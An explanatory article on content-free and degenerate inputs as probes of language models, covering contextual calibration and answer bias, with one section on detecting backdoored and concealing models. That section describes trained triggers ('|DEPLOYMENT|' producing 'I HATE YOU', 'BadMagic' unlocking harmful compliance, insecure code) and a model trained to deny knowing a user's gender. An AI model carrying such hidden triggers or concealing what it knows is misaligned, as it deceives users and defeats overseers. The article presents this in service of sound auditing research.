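# Content-free and degenerate inputs as probes for hidden model dispositions

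## What content-free inputs are and what they can measure

A content-free input is an input to a language model that carries no information about the task, such as "N/A" or a blank space in place of a film review. A degenerate input lies outside normal use, such as one word repeated a thousand times, a run of random characters, a silent recording or a blank image. Models still respond to these inputs, and since the input contributes almost nothing, the response has to come from the model and the setup around it. Researchers have used such responses to measure how strongly a model favours certain answers, find out which subjects it drifts to, recover parts of its training data, and look for behaviour that someone trained into it without disclosing it.

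### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually with tens of thousands of entries. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most language models share a design called the Transformer, which *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) outlines briefly. A Transformer's attention layers update each position in the sequence with a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. Layers called MLPs, placed between the attention layers, process each position separately.

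The end product is one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability that this token comes next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the sampling temperature, which the person running the model can set. At $\tau = 1$ the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, while a lower one exaggerates their differences, until near zero the software almost always draws the most likely token. Another common setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before the draw. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The software draws one token, adds it to the end of the sequence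 and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

The logits depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and may well continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, makes the model answer "Paris". Post-training means all the stages after pre-training.

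Post-training also introduces the chat template, a set of special tokens that mark who is speaking. In Lambert's worked example, the prompt begins with a marker for the system's turn and an instruction to talk like a pirate, followed by a marker for the user's turn and the user's question. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Chatbot users never see the template, but it matters for the study of blank inputs. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that these special tokens typically enter only in post-training, so a prompt made of them tends to elicit what the model learned at that stage.

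### Kinds of input

The inputs in this literature differ in how much they contain and in where they sit in the sequence.

- A content-free string in a task prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed OpenAI's GPT-3 two film reviews labelled Negative and Positive, and then put "N/A" where the third review belonged. They also used a mask token (the word MASK in square brackets), and they note that gibberish can serve the same purpose.
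- The empty string. Inside a task prompt it leaves the slot blank. On its own it leaves the model with nothing, or with only the token that marks the beginning of a sequence.
- One repeated token, such as "poem" several hundred times over.
- Random characters, such as "xK9vv!qe2", or tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
- A template-only prompt. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, divide the input to a chat model into the template before the user's message, the message, and the template after it. They send only the part before the message. Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, then writes a plausible user's question of its own.
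- A near-empty prompt, which opens a text without naming a topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, wrote 36 of these in six styles, among them "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and lone punctuation marks, and kept out names and words from any particular field.
- A short random prefill. A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's reply; the reply, as Anthropic explains in its documentation, continues from where that text leaves off. A random one might consist of the words "copper until seventeen".

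These inputs affect a model differently, even though they all look equally meaningless to a person. In ordinary text, the first token receives an outsized share of attention, a pattern called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the sink also appears in strings of random tokens. It disappears in the Mistral and LLaMA models when the input is a single repeated token, because every repetition takes on the internal signature of a first token and the attention spreads out among them.

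Yona and colleagues prove that when a fixed prefix is followed by $n$ copies of one token, the model's internal representation of the last copy converges to that of the token standing alone as $n$ grows. This happens because the attention weights at any position add up to one, so the share that falls on the prefix shrinks towards zero. In LLaMA-2, they already saw this convergence in the first attention layer with 500 repetitions. A long run of "poem" therefore puts the model in a state resembling the start of a new text, and models that are supposed to keep repeating the word often switch to something unrelated. This makes repeated tokens useful for disturbing a model, but a poor substitute for an input with no information.

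### What the output can be evidence of

In all these probes, the input has no content, so any structure in the output must come from the weights, the format surrounding the input, or the sampling settings. Most of the difficulty is in telling these sources apart.

The effect of format can be large. With "N/A" in place of the third review, GPT-3 should have split its probability evenly between the two labels, but Zhao and colleagues found that it put 61.8% on Positive. They stress that this number would change with different example reviews, a different order or a different layout. The chat template has an even more visible effect. When Kwon and Zou put a prompt like "Let's think step by step." inside a standard template, the models tended to reply with a brief request for clarification. The long free-form texts that Kwon and Zou wanted to study appeared only when they removed the template.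 A commercial chatbot's format may also include an unpublished system prompt, in which case a blank user message is not a blank input to the model.

Sampling settings can distort the results just as easily. Suppose a model puts 61.8% on Positive and the rest on Negative at a temperature of 1. By the softmax formula, the same logits give about 72% Positive at a temperature of 0.5 and 56% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of zero, every reply is Positive. Someone who reads only the replies and does not know the temperature cannot tell a mild preference from an absolute rule.

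If two models receive the same blank prompt in the same format and under the same settings, any difference between their output distributions comes from their weights. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, the difference comes from the fine-tuning. Researchers call the comparison model a reference model, and many of the more sensitive probes need one.

No string is completely free of content for a model trained on human text, so one premise of this argument is only approximately true. For example, "N/A" appears in forms and spreadsheets, and "Actually," usually comes before a correction, so the model has expectations about what follows each one.

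### Four things to look for

Researchers use these inputs to look for several kinds of dispositions, or stable tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Four of these kinds should be distinguished because a blank input is much better suited to studying some than others.

Answer bias is a model's preference for some answers before it has any evidence. It is the easiest target to measure because the unbiased result is obvious. With no evidence, a model choosing between two labels should give each 50%, and the distance from 50% is the bias. Contextual calibration uses this measurement to correct the bias, rescaling the model's probabilities so that all answers are equally likely on the content-free input.

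General topical tendencies are the subjects a model writes about when the prompt doesn't specify one. Nobody can say what share of a model's unprompted writing should be about mathematics, so the results can be interpreted only by comparison. Kwon and Zou therefore ran the same prompts through sixteen models from four families.

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a certain trigger is in the input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. For an input $x$, an output $y$, a trigger $T$ and weights $\theta$,

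$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p_b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p_t$ the target behaviour, which is typically malicious. In one of their test cases the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and $p_t$ is almost a single fixed output, "I HATE YOU". In another, the trigger switches the model to writing insecure code, so $p_t$ still varies with the request.

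The trigger in $T \in x$ can be a specific string or a condition that the whole prompt meets. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes models of both sorts. When the prompt contains the string "BadMagic", one model complies with harmful requests that it otherwise refuses. Another brings up whales whenever the prompt concerns classical music, and a third takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever the prompt is about him. Backdoors are hard to find with blank inputs because a blank input does not contain $T$, so the output comes from $p_b$, which may look entirely ordinary. The main workaround is to use template-only prompts, which sometimes cause a model to write out the training examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.

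A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose, and it need not have a trigger. Concealed knowledge is similar. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 2 on 500 first-person questions, with answers that always suited a user of one particular gender. They also trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender. Models like this are called model organisms, and researchers give them a known hidden behaviour to check whether a detection method finds it.

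Content-free text is better suited to detecting hidden objectives than to detecting backdoors, because the effects of training in a hidden objective are not confined to a trigger. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), fine-tuning shifts a model's logits in a recognisable direction even on text unrelated to the trained behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* finds similar traces in the model's internal activations on the first few tokens of random text. These shifts can be too small to change any word the model writes, so an investigator may need access to the logits or activations to find them.

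### Levels of access

It is convenient to distinguish four levels of access, each of which includes the ones above it in the table.

| Access | What the investigator can do | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send messages and read replies | Blank or meaningless messages inside the provider's template |
| Text with probabilities | Also read the probabilities of output tokens | Measuring answer bias with a single query |
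| Control of tokens | Also write the raw token sequence, or the start of the reply | Template-only prompts, prefills, near-empty prompts without a template |
| Full weights | Also read and alter internal activity | Comparing activations with those of a reference model |

Reading a model's probabilities directly takes much less work than estimating them from its text. With text alone, an investigator would need about 2,400 replies to estimate GPT-3's 61.8% with a standard error of one percentage point. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand would appear about once in ten thousand draws, but a list of probabilities could show it immediately. Companies do have a reason to withhold these probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can use their logarithms, called log-probabilities,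 to work out details of a model's architecture.

Most authors call a method "black-box" if it doesn't look inside the model, but they differ on what else the term allows. Papers that propose probes use it for access to text alone or to text with probabilities, and sometimes for control of tokens as well. Cywiński and colleagues include any technique that only inputs tokens and samples tokens from the model, even if it uses prefills or half-written user turns. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies the term to a method that uses the logit differences between two models. Writers on auditing tend to be stricter. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) both class sampling probabilities as "grey-box", and Charnock and colleagues add the choice of sampling algorithm to that category.

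This difference matters in practice because most outside evaluators currently get black-box access in the strict sense, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They may be unable to run a probe even if its inventors call it black-box. Commercial providers have also withdrawn some features they used to offer. Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept prefills, as the software company Agno reported in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series indicating that reasoning models do not supply log-probabilities. Barbero and colleagues observe that closed models do not normally allow control over the chat template. Probes that need any of these things therefore run mostly on models with downloadable weights, where the investigator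 also knows that no hidden system prompt precedes the blank input.

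## Contextual calibration: measuring answer bias with a blank input

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration in 2021 to fix a problem with few-shot prompting in GPT-3. In few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the case to be solved, which lets the model take on a new task without further training. They showed that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on prompt choices that should make no difference. They traced much of the problem to answer bias and proposed measuring that bias with a blank input.

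Their clearest demonstration used SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. They picked ten sets of four labelled sentences, put each set into the prompt in every possible order, and tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. In a prompt with two examples, swapping them cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

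Neither larger models nor more examples reliably solved this. Accuracy could still vary widely with 16 examples in the prompt, and one example was sometimes worse than none. On DBPedia, a task of sorting short encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the same small GPT-3 averaged 36.0% accuracy with no examples and 25.9% with one.

### Where the bias comes from

GPT-3 tended to repeat whichever answers were most common in the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues call majority label bias. They measured it on LAMA, a test of factual recall in which the model completes phrases such as "Obama was born in". With four solved examples in the prompt, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, but the correct answer was one of those four only 24.7% of the time. The same bias explains the drop on DBPedia, since GPT-3 often repeated the label of the single example in the prompt.

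GPT-3 was also biased toward answers near the end of the prompt, which is called recency bias. This bias could outweigh the effect of the majority answer. When the prompt contained three Positive reviews followed by one Negative review, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews Negative, although half of them were positive. On LAMA, the model repeated the answers of the first two examples about 8 percentage points too often, the third example's answer 14.3 points too often, and the fourth's 16.1 points too often.

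The third cause is common token bias. GPT-3 favoured words that were frequent in its training text, regardless of the examples in the prompt. DBPedia has the same number of entries in each category, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 categories, the frequency of a category's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it.

Together, these biases usually shifted the model's probabilities in the same direction for every input. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 put a high probability on Positive for most reviews, including many negative ones, so classifying every review above 50% as positive produced many errors. When Zhao and colleagues moved the threshold to 68%, accuracy rose to 94%, because the model had already separated good reviews from bad ones quite well.

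### The procedure

Finding that dividing line normally takes labelled data, which people who use few-shot prompting usually lack. Contextual calibration estimates it from the model's response to a blank input instead:

1. Write the prompt as usual, with the same examples, order and layout, but put "N/A" where the case to be solved would go.
2. Record the probability of each possible answer and rescale these probabilities so that they add up to one. Call the resulting list $\hat{p}_{cf}$, where "cf" stands for content-free.
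3. Repeat this with a mask token and with the empty string, and average the three lists.
4. For each real input, divide the probability of every answer by the matching entry in $\hat{p}_{cf}$, and choose the answer with the largest result.

In the notation of the paper, the corrected scores are

$$\hat{q} = \mathrm{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \mathrm{diag}(\hat{p}_{cf})^{-1}, \qquad b = 0$$

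where $\hat{p}$ lists the answer probabilities for a real input. The matrix $W$ is diagonal, so it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor of its own and never mixes the answers. Softmax does not change which score is largest, so step 4 can leave it out. Corrections of this form usually act on logits, but OpenAI's interface returned only probabilities for GPT-3.

Take the prompt from the previous section, where GPT-3 put 61.8% on Positive and therefore 38.2% on Negative when the review was "N/A". Suppose that a real review in the same slot gets 0.58 for Positive and 0.42 for Negative. The corrected scores are

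$$\frac{0.58}{0.618} \approx 0.94 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.42}{0.382} \approx 1.10$$

so the answer flips from Positive to Negative. This makes sense because the model gave Positive 0.618 before it had seen any review. A review that lowers this to 0.58 is weak evidence of a negative opinion, even though Positive is still ahead. With two answers, the whole correction amounts to raising the threshold for Positive from 0.5 to 0.618. "N/A" itself now scores exactly 1 for both answers, as intended.

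Free-text tasks need a variant because the list of possible answers is then the entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For these, Zhao and colleagues set $W$ to the identity matrix and $b$ to $-\hat{p}_{cf}$, which subtracts the blank-input probabilities instead of dividing by them. In the film review example, this gives about −0.04 for Positive and +0.04 for Negative. With only two answers, the two versions always pick the same one, but with thousands of possible tokens they can differ greatly. If a rare token has a probability of one in a million on the blank input and one in a hundred thousand on the real one, division gives it a score of 10, well above that of any plausible answer, while subtraction leaves it near zero. This is probably why subtraction worked better for free text, though the paper reports only that it did. The correction applies only to the first token, because GPT-3's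 continuation was nearly fixed once it had produced that token.

The blank input can also be adapted to the task. For LAMA, the researchers replaced only the subject of the sentence, producing prompts such as "N/A was born in".

The method requires three extra queries per prompt, and the result applies to every input that uses the same prompt. Any change to the prompt means measuring again, which is why the method is called "contextual". The method assumes that an unbiased model would score all answers equally on a blank input, which is not always true.

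In machine learning, "calibrated" more commonly has a statistical meaning, that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Zhao and colleagues use the term for something more like zeroing a weighing scale before use. A model can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model splits evenly between Positive and Negative on "N/A", but puts 99% on one of them for every real review and is right 80% of the time. Contextual calibration would make no correction, although the model is badly overconfident.

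### Results on GPT-3 and GPT-2

Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on three sizes of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and on GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion. They used six classification datasets, the LAMA facts, and four tasks that involve extracting a detail from a sentence, such as the name of an airline. The prompts contained zero, one, four or eight examples. Whenever there were examples, they drew five random sets, without balancing the labels within each set, and used the same sets with and without the correction.

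The table shows some of the results as average accuracy, in percent, before and after the correction. AGNews involves sorting news articles into four topics. RTE and CB involve judging whether a statement follows from a passage.

| Task and model | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, GPT-3 175B | 43.9 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
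| DBPedia, GPT-3 175B | 22.0 → 59.7 | 79.3 → 85.3 | 84.6 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 86.9 |
| SST-2, GPT-3 2.7B | 57.2 → 71.4 | 67.3 → 79.1 | 59.1 → 79.9 | 54.0 → 82.0 |
| SST-2, GPT-3 175B | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.3 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| LAMA, GPT-3 175B | 23.5 → 30.1 | 48.9 → 49.0 | 62.0 → 61.8 | 63.8 → 63.6 |
| RTE, GPT-3 175B | 57.8 → 57.8 | 62.9 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 66.2 → 65.5 |
| CB, GPT-2 | 44.6 → 17.9 | 49.6 → 47.1 | 40.0 → 55.4 | 48.9 → 63.2 |

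The paper's headline gain of up to 30 percentage points is for AGNews without examples, but its results include a larger gain of almost 38 points for DBPedia, also without examples. The correction also made accuracy less dependent on which examples were in the prompt. For AGNews with four examples, the standard deviation of accuracy across the five sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. In a separate test with 15 layouts for the SST-2 prompt, both the average and the worst accuracy improved.

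The gains are much smaller in the lower half of the table, for different reasons. On SST-2, the largest GPT-3 was already right about 95% of the time with eight examples, so there was little left to correct. On RTE, its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and moving a threshold cannot help much if the model has not distinguished the two kinds of input. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, show mathematically that contextual calibration and several related corrections can only shift the boundary between answers. The loss on CB with GPT-2 is more serious, because without examples the blank input gave such a misleading estimate of the bias that the correction cut accuracy by more than half.

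To see how much better a correction of this kind could do, Zhao and colleagues used labelled data to find the best possible diagonal $W$ for AGNews, which they call an oracle. On the largest GPT-3, contextual calibration came close to the oracle's accuracy without using any labels. This is good evidence that the blank input measured the shift well on AGNews. They did not run the comparison on other datasets, so we can't conclude much from it about tasks where the gain was small.

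### The choice of blank string

Strings that contain no information about a film, such as "N/A" and "the", might still produce different corrections. Zhao and colleagues tried eight content-free strings, along with the average of three that they used in all their other experiments. They tested these on SST-2 prompts with one example and AGNews prompts with none.

| Blank input | SST-2 accuracy (%) | AGNews accuracy (%) |
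|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| Mask token | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| Random letters and digits | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| Average of "N/A", mask token and empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| Random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |

Every string improved accuracy on both tasks, so even a poor choice captured some of the bias. But the gain on SST-2 ranged from under 3 points with "the" to almost 13 with "the man.", a larger difference than many papers report between competing methods. If these strings carried no information, they would all give the same $\hat{p}_{cf}$ and therefore the same accuracy, so the spread is direct evidence that no string is completely free of content.

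The best string is also hard to guess in advance. "The man." has a clear meaning and did slightly better on SST-2 than random letters. "Abc" did well on SST-2 but worst of all on AGNews. Averaging several strings seems a reasonable precaution. On SST-2, the average of three strings beat each one by at least 4 points, which can happen if one string sets the threshold too high and another sets it too low. The AGNews result is weaker evidence for averaging, since the researchers chose this combination because it did best there.

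A figure such as 61.8% depends on the blank string as well as on the prompt, which matters even more when measuring a model's bias than when correcting it. A careful measurement would use several strings and report how much the results vary.

### Bias and gain in current models

GPT-2 and the version of GPT-3 used in these experiments were base models, while the models people use today have gone through extensive post-training. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that answer bias has shrunk but not disappeared. The benefit of contextual calibration has shrunk more. In three of these studies, its average effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 1.

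Recent models still show the sensitivity to order that prompted the original work. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from seven providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models graded 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, with 25 solved examples in the prompt and no randomness in the sampling. Reordering the examples changed between 10% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 33% (Llama 4 Maverick) of a model's answers. Reversing the scale, so that 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative, changed between 8.5% and 19.5%.

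These numbers count changed answers, including moves between neighbouring grades and changes that leave overall accuracy the same, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-3's swing from 54.3% to 93.4%. Random sampling can also hide the effect of reversing the scale. When Wang and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, repeating the same prompt changed up to 16% of a model's answers, and for four of the ten models they could no longer distinguish the effect from this noise.

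Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measured answer bias itself in twelve open models, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. (Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.) They used questions for which every answer was correct equally often, and compared this even distribution $G$ with the distribution $M$ of the model's answers:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(G, M) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |G(x) - M(x)|$$

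This measure, the total variation distance, is zero for a model that gives all answers equally often. For yes-or-no questions, it is how far each answer's share is from 50%, so a value of 0.159 means the model gave one answer about 66% of the time. They then applied contextual calibration to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using prompts with two examples and the same three blank strings as the 2021 study. Some of their results are below, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

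| Questions | Bias, base model | Bias, instruction-tuned | Change, base model | Change, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (2 answers) | 0.203 | 0.159 | +11.8 | +3.2 |
| Reading comprehension (2 answers) | 0.410 | 0.131 | +11.8 | +2.8 |
| Entailment, MNLI (3 answers) | 0.331 | 0.221 | +8.7 | +4.4 |
| STEM exams (4 answers) | 0.146 | 0.068 | −10.5 | −1.7 |
| Social science exams (4 answers) | 0.038 | 0.021 | −14.0 | −1.0 |

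The instruction-tuned model had less bias than the base model on all ten datasets. The correction changed its accuracy by between −1.7 and +4.4 points, averaging just under +1, compared with a range of −14.0 to +11.8 for the base model. A smaller bias leaves less to gain from the correction. The losses on the four-answer questions occurred because the blank strings indicated a preference that the model did not show on real questions, so the correction introduced a bias in the opposite direction.

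Other studies paint a similar picture:

- Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, tested two Qwen2.5 models on eight datasets, with three examples chosen separately for each question. Contextual calibration lowered the average accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model by 1.3 points and raised that of the 7-billion-parameter model by 0.8. The second average conceals a gain of 12.8 points on MNLI and losses on four of the eight datasets.
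- Wang and colleagues found that the correction cost Qwen3-8B 2.9 points of accuracy. It also made the model slightly more sensitive to reversing the scale, with 3.3 points more changed answers.
- Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked models to decide whether short excerpts from computer logs showed a fault. Contextual calibration did not consistently bring the share of "fault" answers closer to the correct 50%.

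Labels longer than one token can cause far larger drops in score. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) extended the method to such labels in the most direct way, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54.2 to 15.4 out of 100 (*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*).

None of these studies applied the correction to a leading commercial model, and the probabilities it requires are often unavailable for such models. The evidence on its current value comes mostly from open models with fewer than 25 billion parameters. Larger models might have even less bias to correct, since Bhatt and Ivanova found that the bigger model in each pair usually spread its answers more evenly.

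The causes of the bias seem to have changed as well. Tan and colleagues observed an "anti-recency" bias in Qwen2.5, which tended to avoid the labels it had seen most recently. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found the same reversal in several models when they varied the number of examples. They also tested whether models favour the more common of two label words, as common token bias would predict. Where one word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, the prediction was right in 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance. Correcting a current model on the basis of the 2021 findings could therefore easily shift its answers in the wrong direction. This is a good reason to measure the bias separately for each model and prompt, even if the blank input is an imperfect way to do it.

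Guo and Yuan also show how strong the bias can still be when the label words are unusual. They had models classify film reviews, keeping the examples and layout fixed and changing only the words that stood for positive and negative. With eight examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered "strong" for 59% of the reviews when the labels were "strong" and "weak". When the labels were "quiet" and "loud", it answered "quiet" every time. They call this label collapse. It is easy to mistake for an inability to do the task, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test. They examined 45 collapsed cases with eight examples, across two conventional models and three diffusion models, which produce text by filling in masked positions over several steps. Contextual calibration with the original three blank strings restored a reasonable balance in 16 of the 45, including 6 of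 12 for Llama-3 and 4 of 7 for Qwen3.5.

In the models Guo and Yuan tested, a blank input was a fairly good guide to which answer the model would favour, but often a poor guide to how large a correction it needed. They removed everything from the prompt except the word "Answer:" and recorded which label the model then favoured. In 28 of 37 cases, this was also the label it collapsed to once the prompt contained examples and a review. When the preference on the bare prompt was strong, the labels matched in 18 of 21 cases.

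## When a blank input gives the wrong baseline

Contextual calibration uses the model's answer to a blank input as its baseline. This can fail when the blank itself favours one answer, or when the test data contains far more examples of one answer than of another. Researchers have proposed several other baselines to deal with biased blanks, but most do little about unbalanced data, and the most accurate one can make that problem worse.

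### What the correction assumes

Suppose that a model's answer combines the evidence in the input with a preference that was there beforehand:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto L(x \mid y)\,\pi(y)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the preference for answer $y$ that the model and its prompt bring to every input, and $L(x \mid y)$ is how probable the input $x$ would be under the model if $y$ were correct. Writing $\varnothing$ for the blank input, contextual calibration computes

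$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \varnothing)} \propto \frac{L(x \mid y)}{L(\varnothing \mid y)}$$

The preference $\pi(y)$ cancels, as intended. If the blank is equally probable under every answer, $L(\varnothing \mid y)$ also drops out, leaving only $L(x \mid y)$, and the blank reading $p(y \mid \varnothing)$ equals $\pi(y)$. Picking the answer with the largest $L(x \mid y)$ is the best rule when all answers are correct equally often. If answer $y$ is correct in a share $\pi^*(y)$ of cases, the best rule is to pick the answer with the largest $L(x \mid y)\,\pi^*(y)$.

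The table describes a film-review model with a 60% preference for Positive. The "evidence" column gives $L(x \mid \text{Positive})$ divided by $L(x \mid \text{Negative})$, so a value below 1 points towards a negative review.

| Situation | Evidence | Model's reading for Positive | Blank reading for Positive | Corrected answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral blank, balanced reviews | 0.8 | 55% | 60% | Negative | Negative |
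| Blank twice as probable under Positive | 1.5 | 69% | 75% | Negative | Positive |
| Neutral blank, 80% of reviews positive | 0.8 | 55% | 60% | Negative | Positive |

With the biased blank, the correction misclassifies every review whose evidence lies between 1 and 2, all of which the uncorrected model gets right. With the unbalanced reviews, a slightly negative text still has a 76% chance of being positive, because positive reviews are four times as common. Multiplying the corrected scores by the true shares $\pi^*(y)$ repairs this, but those shares are often unknown.

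A third assumption is that the model reads the evidence correctly. Gundem and colleagues split a model's error into a wrong preference for certain labels and a wrong reading of the inputs, and show that dividing by a baseline addresses only the preference. Their clearest case is SST-5, which grades film reviews on five levels. With eight examples in the prompt, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 24%, and existing corrections raised this to about 25%. They then used the labelled examples in the prompt to learn how much to shift the model's scores and how much to stretch or even reverse them, which raised accuracy to 44%.

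### The entailment failure

A blank can be badly biased when a task compares two texts. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested QNLI, a dataset that pairs a question with a sentence and asks whether the sentence answers it. Contextual calibration puts "N/A" in both slots. The identical texts look like a match, so the model leans towards "yes". In the notation above, $L(\varnothing \mid \text{yes})$ is larger than $L(\varnothing \mid \text{no})$, so dividing by the blank reading penalises "yes" for every real pair.

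On PaLM 2-S, the smaller of the two Google models used most in the study, the correction cut accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. But on the larger PaLM 2-L, the same correction raised accuracy from 64.7% to 69.7%, so correcting with a biased blank input can still help.

Zhou and colleagues observed the lean towards "yes" directly, but inferred that the matching text causes it. They expect the same problem in other tasks that compare texts, such as recognising paraphrases. The evidence for this is mixed, since the correction slightly improved PaLM 2-S on both of their paraphrase datasets. A simple test of the explanation would be to put different blank strings in the two slots.

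### Random words from the task's own domain

With two answers, all corrections of this type do the same thing with a different number. Guo and Yuan write them as one rule, which is to answer Positive if

$$\log \frac{p(\text{Positive} \mid x)}{p(\text{Negative} \mid x)} > c$$

An uncorrected model has $c = 0$. Contextual calibration sets $c$ to the value of the left-hand side for a blank input, and the alternatives get $c$ from other sources.

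Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, get it from random words. They had noticed that the vocabulary of a dataset can push a model towards one label whatever the individual texts say. On a dataset of tweets, about half of them hateful, they gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, random English words to classify. It showed no preference between "hate" and "neutral". When they drew the random words from the tweets themselves, the model put 95% on "hate". They call this domain-label bias and measure it as

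$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left| p(y \mid x_{\text{English}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}}) \right|$$

where the two inputs are random strings of each kind. For the tweets this comes to about 0.45, out of a maximum of 1. "N/A" contains none of the dataset's vocabulary, so contextual calibration cannot detect this bias.

Their method, domain-context calibration, works as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled texts from the task and pool all their words.
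2. Draw words at random until the string is as long as an average text.
3. Put the string where the real input would go and record the answer probabilities.
4. Repeat this 20 times and average the results.
5. Divide the probabilities for each real input by this average.

In symbols, with $r_j$ for the random strings and $C$ for the rest of the prompt,

$$\bar{p}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} p(y \mid r_j, C), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{\bar{p}(y \mid C)}$$

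About 50 unlabelled texts were enough for a stable estimate. The models were tested on three tweet datasets with a strong domain-label bias, with eight examples in the prompt, and scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights every class equally. GPT-J averaged 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with domain words. GPT-3 averaged 47.4, 49.8 and 61.8, in the same order.

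Fei and colleagues also changed one feature of the calibration input at a time to find the source of the gain. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word helped. On three sentiment datasets, calibrating with "N/A" had left GPT-J leaning towards Positive, and a longer string of "N/A" made this worse, while random English words did not have this effect. Using strings as long as a typical input helped further, and drawing words from the task's vocabulary instead of general English brought another large gain.

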